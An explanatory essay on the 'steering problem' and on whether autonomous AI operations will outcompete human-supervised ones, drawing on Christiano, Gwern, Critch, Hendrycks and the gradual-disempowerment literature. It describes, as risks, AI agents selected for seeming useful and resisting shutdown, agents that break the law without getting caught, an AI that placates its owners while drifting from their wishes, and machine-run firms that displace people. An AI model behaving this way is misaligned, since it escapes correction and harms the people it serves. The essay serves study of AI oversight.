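# The steering problem: will autonomous AI operations outcompete human-supervised ones, and can that be prevented?

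## What the steering problem is

The steering problem is the AI safety question of how people can make AI systems with human-level abilities as useful as a capable person who wants to help. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, posed it in a 2014 document called *The steering problem*, which the website Arbital hosts. While answering an objection in that document, he argued briefly that people could stay involved in everything important that AI systems do, but would become a bottleneck. Operations that let the machines decide for themselves would then probably outcompete the rest.

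### The question

Christiano observed that most AI research tries to reproduce human abilities such as learning, reasoning and planning. He asked what people would do with those abilities once they had them. The steering problem, roughly in his words, is whether someone with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities can write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities.

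A black box is a component that a programmer can use without knowing how it works, relying only on a guarantee about the quality of its output. Christiano measured that quality against an imaginary person called Hugh. One of his boxes takes a statement, returns a probability that it is true, and counts as "Hugh-level" if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. Another learns from labelled examples and guesses the next label at least as well, on average, as Hugh would. Christiano granted that real AI systems come with no such guarantees, but he wanted a problem that people could work on before those systems existed. He also thought a problem that is hard even with these guarantees may well stay hard without them.

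He also considered a box with unlimited computing power, able to run any algorithm in a single step, and wrote that even then it is not immediately clear how to solve the steering problem. The difficulty lies in defining the goal, not in a shortage of computing, because "be as useful as possible" lacks the exact meaning that "predict well" has.

Christiano's example is an AI whose task is to run an academic conference. How should it make its decisions? The owner could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but the requirements are so many and so varied that this would take forever, if anyone could do it at all. The AI could imitate successful organisers. Then it can never do better than they do, and it will probably do worse unless somebody explains to it which features of their conferences matter and why. Or the owner could tell it to maximise satisfaction with the conference,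 in which case somebody has to measure satisfaction. A thorough evaluation would add a great deal to the cost of the conference. With a cheap one, the owner gets a conference that does well on the cheap measure. (If the measure is a questionnaire that guests fill in after the closing dinner, expect a very good dinner.)

Verification cost is the time and money it takes to find out whether a piece of AI work is what was wanted, and much of the later dispute depends on how large this cost is. An organiser who actually cares about the conference spares the owner most of this cost, because they can work without oversight and nobody needs to check the results twice.

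Christiano defines "as useful as Hugh" in terms of projects. Suppose that Hugh is available remotely, in as many copies as a project's resources allow, and that consulting him takes as long as consulting one of the black boxes. A program is as useful as Hugh for running conferences if anyone with a plan for running one with Hugh's help can efficiently convert it into a plan that uses the program instead. The new plan must not take much more time, computation or other resources, need much more human labour, or have significant extra side effects. The definition covers every such plan because a clever way to use a program doesn't help an owner who cannot find it.

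The condition on human labour matters most for what follows. A program might organise excellent conferences, but only if a committee of professors reads and approves each decision. By Christiano's definition, that program is not as useful as Hugh, because Hugh needs no committee. The definition therefore counts the human labour spent on supervision against a program, even before competition is considered.

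"Well-motivated" is the loosest term of the lot. Christiano suggested that it could simply mean motivated to help the user's project succeed.

Hugh stops being a useful benchmark once machines are better than people at most things, and Christiano wanted solutions that would keep working past that point. For that case, he described an ideal system that works towards its owner's interests and is nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build with the same abilities. Because the comparison is now with another machine, a system can serve its owner faithfully, do everything a good human would have done, and still fall short because somebody else's system is faster.

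### Where competition enters

One seemingly easy way to avoid these problems is for people to keep making the decisions and use AI systems as assistants and tools. Nobody then has to define a good conference, because a human organiser can recognise one.

Christiano answered this objection under the heading "Why is autonomy necessary?". He agreed that human oversight is the appropriate solution as long as AI systems remain relatively limited, but he expected it to fail at scale because it would be too expensive and too slow, and the overseers would not understand what they were overseeing. Keeping people involved in all important automation might still be possible, but it would eventually become a serious bottleneck as tasks that need no oversight became ever more efficient. He concluded that without explicit coordination and a willingness to make short-term sacrifices, "it seems likely" that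 the more autonomous operations will outcompete the others.

He gave this forecast one paragraph, hedged it, and allowed for a way it might not come true. It requires only that some competitors bear a burden that others avoid. It does not depend on AI systems being hostile, or on anyone wanting to remove people from decisions.

Christiano mentioned competition in one other place in the document, when explaining why the problem matters. He imagined autonomous corporations, built out of black boxes, that are very good at maximising growth. If the boxes were cheaper than human workers, such corporations could displace conventional ones. They might then pay people to protect them or campaign to change policy, until they were hard to uproot even if they served no one's interests. His worry there was that machines might end up pursuing growth because it is easy to define and most of what people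 value is not. The problem in the passage on autonomy would arise even for machines with unobjectionable goals, so long as people insisted on checking their work.

Christiano announced the document in a forum post of the same title, where he said that the steering problem captures a large part of what most people mean by the AI safety problem, though not all of it. It leaves out, for example, the possibility that developers might accidentally introduce unwanted goals while building the AI's abilities. He had also come to think the problem was easier than he first supposed. A follow-up on Arbital, *The state of the steering problem*, repeats that judgment and states the question more briefly: given some powerful AI capabilities, how can people engineer a system that is "both efficient and aligned with human interests"?

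*The Steering Problem* (2018), the version many readers know, is an abridgement published that November on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, as part of a series of Christiano's posts. It keeps the conference, Hugh, the definitions and the growth-maximising corporations but stops just before the objections, so it omits the section on autonomy, which explains why people cannot simply stay in charge. According to a closing note, later posts in the series supersede most of the original. One commenter who had read much of the series twice still could not see the point of introducing the steering problem.

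### Who decides, and who could stop it

Here, a supervised operation is a firm, army or project in which people must understand and approve the important decisions its AI systems make. In an autonomous operation, the AI systems make and carry out those decisions without waiting for human approval. Most organisations fall somewhere between the two, and two older pairs of terms help describe where.

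A human is *in the loop* when an action goes ahead only after a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. One product can combine both. According to OpenAI's description of its model *GPT-6 Astra*, in the company's coding agent, Codex, the model can send its user a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. The user is therefore on the loop for routine decisions and in the loop for consequential ones. This depends on the model correctly identifying which decisions are consequential. If it treats a consequential decision as routine, it makes that decision itself without the user noticing.

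Being in the loop does not guarantee control either. Oversight is *nominal* when a person formally approves decisions, and *effective* when that person could notice a bad one and stop it. In the conference example, a programme chair who signs off three hundred AI-written rejections in an afternoon is in the loop for every one, but is unlikely to catch any that are unfair. A colleague who approves nothing in advance, but reads a random sample carefully and has the authority to halt the process, is only on the loop and may well have more control. The distinction matters for any claim that supervision survives competition, because a firm can keep requiring human approval after people have stopped scrutinising the decisions. Researchers on scalable oversight hope to keep oversight effective as the work gets harder, using methods that let people judge, with AI help, work they could not judge alone.

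### Aligned, supervised, competitive

People often run together whether an AI system is aligned, whether anyone supervises it, and whether it is competitive.

Christiano's post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it fails. By this definition, an AI that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its user wants them is still aligned. Christiano accepts that one could defend a broader definition that also requires the AI to be right about what the person wants, but he thinks it would include many problems that are less urgent and probably call for quite different techniques.

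Misaligned AI would look fairly familiar, like a bad employee. Christiano accepted that comparison in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, but said the number would be much larger. If machines do virtually all the important intellectual work, he said, it is as if there were ten bad employees for every human being.

Supervision concerns who makes the decisions, and it can partly substitute for alignment. A worker who cares only about pay will still do good work where the boss can check it. Christiano's 2014 document discusses AI systems that work for reward in this way and points out their weakness: they maximise whatever the boss evaluates, which nearly always differs somewhat from what the boss wants.

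Competitiveness is how well an operation fares against its rivals. The *alignment tax* links it to the other two. This is how much more expensive, slower or less capable a safe or supervised system is than the best unsafe one. Suppose an unsupervised AI can organise a conference for $100,000, and the same AI with a human committee checking it needs $120,000 and an extra month. The tax is $20,000 and a month. If the tax is close to zero, nobody has a competitive reason to cut corners. If it is large, the supervised organiser needs customers who will pay extra for supervision, or rules that hold its rivals to the same standard.

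Almost any combination of the three properties can occur. Hugh, if he were a machine, would be aligned and competitive but unsupervised. The growth-maximising corporation is competitive but neither aligned nor supervised. An AI that waits for its committee may be aligned and supervised but uncompetitive, losing its best speakers to a conference that sent out invitations a month earlier. The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence. If a firm dismisses its human reviewers and its profits rise, that is some evidence about competitiveness but very little about alignment.

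In these terms, the steering problem is how to achieve both alignment and competitiveness with very little supervision. In his follow-up, Christiano assumes that a modest amount of human labour is available to oversee the machines. The competition argument is about what happens to those who try to rely on supervision instead of alignment.

### The question in late 2026

In 2014 Christiano thought machines would probably not reproduce human abilities within the next few decades. By October 2026 agents at OpenAI were completing on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes humans as "still central". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that progress remains exponential on some kinds of task but that models are weaker where the work calls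 for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found human researchers still in control of AI research at Anthropic, another leading developer, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

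Christiano predicted in 2014 that autonomous operations would probably outcompete supervised ones, because supervision becomes more of a burden as machines become more capable. Some writers expect people to lose influence without anyone choosing that outcome, as firms and governments hand over one decision after another for reasons that seem sound at the time. Others think supervision saves more money than it costs, because unsupervised systems make expensive mistakes. Some more hopeful alignment researchers think AI systems can become trustworthy enough to run unsupervised, which would remove the trade-off between supervision and competitiveness. As a fallback, Christiano left open the possibility of an agreement to hold back, but people disagree about whether companies and states could make one and keep it.

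## The argument that autonomous operations win

Christiano's one-paragraph forecast leaves several steps to the reader. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems come to do important work as well without a person's approval as with it.
2. Supervising them means that people understand and approve each important decision.
3. Approval takes human time, which does not get cheaper or faster at anything like the rate the machines do.
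4. Nobody makes operators pay for skipping approval, and rivals have no agreement to hold back.
5. Cheaper and faster operations grow faster, and growth decides who survives.

Therefore, autonomous operations outcompete supervised ones.

Christiano argued mainly for the third premise and, apart from his exception for coordination, took the rest more or less for granted.

### Number, speed and difficulty

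Christiano asked his readers to imagine a million people overseeing a billion machines, or a trillion, each about as capable as a person. With a billion machines, each overseer is responsible for a thousand of them, and in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds per machine to find out what it did that day, judge it and sign it off. With a trillion, the overseer has about 0.03 seconds per machine.

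Hiring more reviewers would address this, but their wages would make supervised operations more expensive. Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour and a machine costs 10 cents an hour. If each reviewer oversees ten machines, supervision adds $5 to every machine-hour, making it 51 times as expensive as it would be unsupervised. With a thousand machines per reviewer, supervision adds only 5 cents, but the reviewer is back to 29 seconds per machine.

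Management scholars call the number of workers one manager can effectively direct the *span of control*. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, ask how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even one agent already strains the span of control of the person legally responsible for it, and that the mismatch becomes acute with many. Firms that overload their reviewers may not notice that oversight has become nominal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which reviewers over-trust the output, approve requests by reflex and eventually disengage, possibly long before anything visibly goes wrong.

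Speed is a separate problem. Christiano's example was engineers overseeing individual Google searches. Google was handling more than five trillion searches a year by early 2025, or about 160,000 a second, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). If an engineer needed ten seconds to approve each search, Google would need about 1.6 million engineers working at all times. Even then, every user would wait an extra ten seconds, because adding staff doesn't make each approval faster.

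As an example of work too difficult for its overseer, Christiano imagined a physics undergraduate overseeing a team of world-class physicists. Money helps even less here, since a thousand undergraduates would understand the physics no better than one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a version of this problem with present-day agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on studies of automation. To approve a step properly, the overseer has to judge it as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and everything it did before. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. They also argue that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it.

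All three problems get worse when the decisions are about how to think. Christiano pointed out that before a team of people produces a plan, it decides how to plan. It looks for relevant information, talks to experts, picks the most important questions and divides up its resources. A machine has to make many such choices very quickly. If each of the thousand machines above makes a thousand of them in a day, the overseer's 29 seconds per machine shrinks to 0.03 seconds per choice. Many of the choices would also make little sense to someone who had not followed the earlier reasoning. Christiano concluded that if people had to oversee every step, the system would be less useful than a black box that outputs good plans.

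In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. A person reading full time would need more than 3,000 years to read that much, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

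### The speed limit

Suppose a project used to take one year, and a share *h* of that time consists of work that a person must still do. Machines now do everything else *k* times faster. The human part still takes *h* years and the rest takes (1 − *h*)/*k* years, so the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence. However large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*. If people do 5% of the original work, the limit is a 20-fold speed-up.

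| Speed of the machines (*k*) | Speed-up with a person doing 5% | Speed-up with no person | Advantage of the autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 1.45 times |
| 100 | 17 | 100 | 6 times |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1,000 | 51 times |

The last column equals 1 + *h*(*k* − 1), so it keeps growing as the machines improve, even though the person does no more work than before. To stay within 10% of an autonomous rival, the supervised operation has to cut the human share from 5% to about 0.1% when *k* is 100, and to about 0.01% when *k* is 1,000.

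*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same law to human judgment in AI-assisted work and reaches a fairly pessimistic conclusion. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and people spend effort on saying what they want, checking the output, correcting it and breaking the task into pieces. Each kind of effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task twice as long needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision (in one simulation, from 0.84 units to 0.36), but total effort still grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. It does not hold where a computer can check the work and the agent needs little instruction, or where the agent learns what its user wants as it works.

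Liang's own arithmetic also gives supervised operations a better chance than the headline result suggests. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person has to check in every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80%. At 99.9%, the person can wait 223 steps. Each tenfold drop in the error rate therefore cuts the number of checks about tenfold, provided that a longer stretch takes no longer to check. A supervised firm could roughly keep its competitive position if machines' error rate fell tenfold every time they became ten times faster. But reliability may not improve that fast, and improving it wouldn't reduce the time people spend deciding what they want.

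Liang and Christiano also disagree about what the human share contains. Christiano sees it as mostly approval, which a rival can simply drop. Liang sees much of it as people working out and explaining what they want in situations new to the agent, and a rival that drops this will produce the wrong thing very fast.

### From a growth gap to displacement

Suppose that supervised firms hold 90% of a market, autonomous firms hold the other 10%, and the supervised firms grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly. If growth is continuous, the ratio of supervised to autonomous market share after *t* years is 9e^(−0.05*t*). The shares are equal when this ratio is 1, so *t* = ln 9 / 0.05, or about 44 years. With a growth gap of 50 points, they are equal after about 4.4 years. If the supervised firms started with 99% of the market, these times would only about double.

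A sixfold advantage in speed can produce a much smaller gap in growth, because much of what a firm does depends on things that machines can't speed up, such as clinical trials, construction and customers' decisions. If these take up 30% of the original time, human approval takes 5%, and machines do the rest 100 times faster, the supervised firm speeds up by a factor of 2.8 and the autonomous one by 3.3, an advantage of only about 16%. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones argue more generally that economic growth with AI depends less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Approval therefore matters most in work that is almost entirely digital, and much less where something physical sets the pace.

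*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared a simulated economy that uses AI only to assist people with one that lets AI agents replace workers and researchers. Across 1,000 simulations running from 2025 to 2045, the economy with autonomous agents grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and ended up about 3.6 times as large. In the market described above, a gap of 3.8 points would bring parity after about 58 years. In some simulations the gap exceeded 10 points, which would bring parity within 22 years.

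The autonomous economy wins in large part because Sytsma ties growth in the assistive economy to the human population and assumes that the autonomous agents are safe, aligned and easy to introduce. Even so, the assistive economy came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the simulations, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Economies where agents made up 10–50% of researchers gained only marginally, and the large advantages appeared above 90%. If that is right, a country or company that keeps people in half of its research gives up most of the extra growth and will be strongly tempted to remove them.

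The market-share calculation assumes that supervised firms will all keep their reviewers, in which case they would take 44 years to lose half the market. But a firm that sees its share slipping can dismiss its reviewers within a month. This is the quickest way for supervision to disappear, and it could happen much sooner.

Displacement is also worrying because it could be hard to reverse. The autonomous corporations in Christiano's steering document could buy protection, lobby, spread across the world and make well-crafted moral appeals for equal treatment. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) used PepsiCo to explain why this has not happened already. It would be surprising if PepsiCo controlled 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cares about, because the company is "just a bunch of humans working together", with legal duties to other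 humans. Putting machines in management would weaken that restraint. He imagined a minority of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. He thought the AI systems left to themselves would outnumber and outperform those under close human management. He flagged this part of the post as speculative.

Human institutions also tend to drift. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, observes that it is hard to find managers who precisely share one's values, so each generation puts an organisation's resources to slightly different ends. He regards this as a quirk of human biology and expects people to have much more control over technologies they design themselves. An organisation run by machines might then keep the same goals indefinitely, including bad ones. (In the scenario known as the production web, such firms end up trading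 mostly with one another.)

### Gwern's version: tools and agents

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen reached a similar conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), while arguing against a different safety proposal. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays good routes but leaves the driving to the user. A *tool AI* works out the best action and explains it to a person, whereas an *agent AI* takes the action itself. A business that uses only tool AIs keeps a human in the loop for every recommendation.

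Gwern's economic argument also starts from Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a high-speed trading system, no improvement to the rest can make the system more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, replacing the person becomes more valuable, and a much cheaper or faster replacement may be worthwhile even if it is worse in many other respects. Gwern adds that customers want the action itself; for example, they would rather be at their destination than have excellent directions to it.

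Christiano's argument depends only on people being slow and expensive. Gwern thinks they can also make the results worse, and cites "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. Gwern says that by about 2007, human errors were deciding more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's role had shrunk to preparing openings beforehand. Chess is a favourable case for Gwern's argument, since everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a program can practise against itself.

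Gwern's second argument is that agents are more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can act can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem and which experiment to run next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human games, and improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. The choices Christiano calls "thinking about thinking", which people are least able to supervise, are also the ones that make the system better.

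Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent that takes no actions except talking is a tool, so an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, provided that it learns when not to act. The same reasoning applies to firms. A supervised firm must pay for review everywhere, while an autonomous firm can choose to pay for it only where it is worth the money. The autonomous firm should therefore never do worse by its own measure of success, as long as it can tell where review is worthwhile. That is hard to tell, because a firm often discovers that it needed a reviewer only after something has gone wrong.

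Gwern acknowledged that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters or simultaneous failures, such as somebody hacking an entire drone fleet, "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to remain.

### Where the argument could fail

The speed-limit calculation assumes that autonomous and supervised work are equally good. Suppose instead that the human approver catches every serious mistake. In the time the supervised operation completes 17 projects, the autonomous one attempts 100. If a failed project is simply worthless, the autonomous operation stays ahead until 83% of its projects fail. If each failure costs as much as ten successes earn, it falls behind once about 7.5% fail, and if each costs as much as a hundred successes earn, once about 0.8% do. Whether supervision pays therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst mistakes are and how often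 people would really catch them. Catalini, Hui and Wu have built an economic model around the cost of checking AI work. If the damage falls on outsiders (an *externality*, in economists' language), the operator may profit from dropping supervision even when society as a whole does not.

Autonomy may also carry penalties, since courts can hold a person liable for what an agent does, and customers or governments can require a human signature. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring can make AI so expensive for high-stakes tasks that human workers are cheaper, in which case the supervised AI firm loses to one that uses human workers instead. Christiano himself thought that coordination was more likely to prevent machines from steering society than to prevent faster growth or falling wages, because people would have to give up less. They might still have to give up a lot. In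 Sytsma's model, forgoing autonomous agents until 2045 makes economic sense only if the benefits outside the model, such as safety, are worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP.

The argument assumes that a supervisor must approve each decision, which is the assumption that engineers have the best chance of getting around. People run Google's search engine without approving individual searches. An overseer with a thousand machines could pick ten at random each day and spend 48 minutes on each, instead of 29 seconds on every machine. Each machine would then be inspected carefully about once every hundred days. In his document, Christiano lists random audits, automated audits and audits of the auditors among the possible tools, but adds that nobody had yet combined them convincingly. Audits work best when people can undo the damage. They are a poor safeguard against a single irreversible decision,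 for which Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls.

Some work needs even less human attention because a computer can check it. After OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof, another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so nobody had to read the 130 billion tokens to find out whether the proof was valid. Few business decisions can be checked this way. AI agents can monitor other agents, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the monitors are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch.

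People are already moving away from approving each step their agents take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt their agents more often. The agents also check in more as tasks become more complex. This looks like a shift from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). How well this preserves supervision depends on whether users interrupt at the right moments, which can't be determined from the number of interruptions.

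Faster growth does not always eliminate the slower competitor. If supervised firms grow by 2% a year and autonomous ones by 7%, after 44 years the supervised firms will have lost their majority but grown to 2.4 times their original size. A hospital whose doctors approve every treatment plan can last indefinitely if its patients want this supervision and will pay for it. An army that waits for approvals, however, could lose a war to a faster opponent within days, regardless of how fast either side's economy is growing.

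## The view that competition takes decisions from people without anyone choosing it

In Christiano's argument, someone at each firm decides whether to keep the reviewers. More pessimistic writers think these individual choices hardly matter, because competition pushes nearly all of them in the same direction. People could then lose control of the economy, and later of much else, even if every manager, voter and general acted sensibly.

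### The production web

The best-known story of this kind is in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. It begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let it direct their staff, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and can negotiate more of them at once, so they increasingly trade with one another. This group, the *production web*, starts with companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, then adds manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually it can run without any input from outside. One member adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management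 software itself. Within a few years most of the companies have retired all their human workers with very generous packages.

Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody has an obvious complaint yet. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the record of their transactions. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can do little, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for daily life. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

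Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending each time. In the second version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In the third, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones either follow or lose importance.

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it resumes after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front and back can change places, and the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

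In the production web, competition keeps the process moving in the same direction because faster producers expand and slower ones shrink, whoever runs them. Shutting down or fixing a single company therefore achieves little. Critch would also reduce the competitive pressure itself to a tolerable level, though he says researchers still have to work out what "tolerable" means in each industry.

Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending is not much evidence, but they do help show which details matter. The order in which jobs disappear and the fate of the banks make no difference to the ending. In every version, though, governments fall behind and no company uses its machines to protect its owners.

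### What gets copied

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals, their planning ability and the limits their owners set. Developers build new agents by copying or adapting old ones, or by reusing their training data and designs. Companies adopt some agents much more widely than others.

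In Hendrycks's account, agents with more freedom spread because they get more done. Supervisors check an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as "plan a new marketing campaign", and gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Looser legal limits also give an agent an advantage, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can and also take some profitable illegal actions.

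Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis for applying selection outside biology. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose half of all agents wait for approval (*z* = 0), half act without it (*z* = 1), and firms copy the second kind 20% more often. The first term is then 0.05/1.1, so the autonomous share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation. If nothing else changes, the share reaches 86% after ten generations.

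The second term covers what people do to the copies. If owners or regulators put one in every twelve autonomous copies back under supervision, the two terms cancel and the autonomous share stays at 50%. Selection therefore takes decisions from people only if they return a smaller fraction than this. Hendrycks expects their response to be too weak, because the owners are also competing and because AI generations could become far shorter than the time people need to react.

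Hendrycks also argues that selection will make AI agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. This step is weaker, because companies that buy AI agents can choose the ones that do as they are told, much as farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the customer among the traits that help an agent spread, but he also lists merely *appearing* useful and being hard to switch off. Customers can select for real usefulness only if they can distinguish it from apparent usefulness, so his argument is most convincing where usefulness is hard to verify.

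His historical evidence is that AI developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself to play better than Deep Blue, but its play is much harder to explain, and language models have picked up abilities that their developers neither planned nor expected. These examples show that developers will accept less understanding in return for better results, but not that their customers will stop approving decisions.

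### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why handing decisions to machines could be dangerous even if each machine does what its operator asked. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people in these ways.

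In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines do the work, most people lose their wages and with them much of their say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put firms at a significant disadvantage, for much the same reason as Christiano. They also say people will stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which will speed up the change. Tax and regulation favour machines too, because employers have to meet safety standards and pay social contributions for human workers.

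Governments funded by their citizens' taxes have a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. *Rentier states*, which are funded by oil or similar revenue, have less reason to, and taxes on AI profits could put every government in that position. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which has always limited what rulers can do to their own people, but machines in those jobs might never refuse.

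The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems might keep it going without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Although the actual harm was small, users shared Sydney's outbursts, which became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

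Using one of these institutions to correct another may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, the problem would move from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same pressure inside government. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions that see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it.

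In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little influence. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy still looks wealthy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why people might be unable to change their minds later. Once AI-run operations set the pace of business, firms need more AI just to keep up. Their staff lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. Armies cannot give up AI without being outmatched. People lose control through a series of small decisions, each "justified by time saved or costs reduced". The paper also advises states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because their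 strength will depend on it. The problem is hard because this may well be good advice for each state separately.

This view rests largely on reasoning from incentives and historical analogies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, even for military systems alone, and that people might not detect it until they had already given up authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, does not count every act of deference as a loss of power. Its link to the larger scenario is conditional. If people working with AI produce work that departs from human values and still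 outcompete people working alone, more and more important work will depart from those values.

### Where would a well-aligned firm go wrong?

Christiano thought the production web was really a story about misaligned machines. In the comments under Critch's post, he pointed out that a firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate everything, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. He asked at what point such a firm would do something its owners objected to, and why machines that could secure electricity and new factories for themselves couldn't also secure food for their owners. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong.

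Critch replied that by then the board would have stopped holding those meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the directors' comments bring its decisions closer to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to carry on without them. It may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch thinks the failure lies in how the firms interact, since each is doing roughly what its owners told it to do.

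Christiano was not persuaded. He said that an AI that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment, and that the fault is in the AI if only constant checking prevents the drift.

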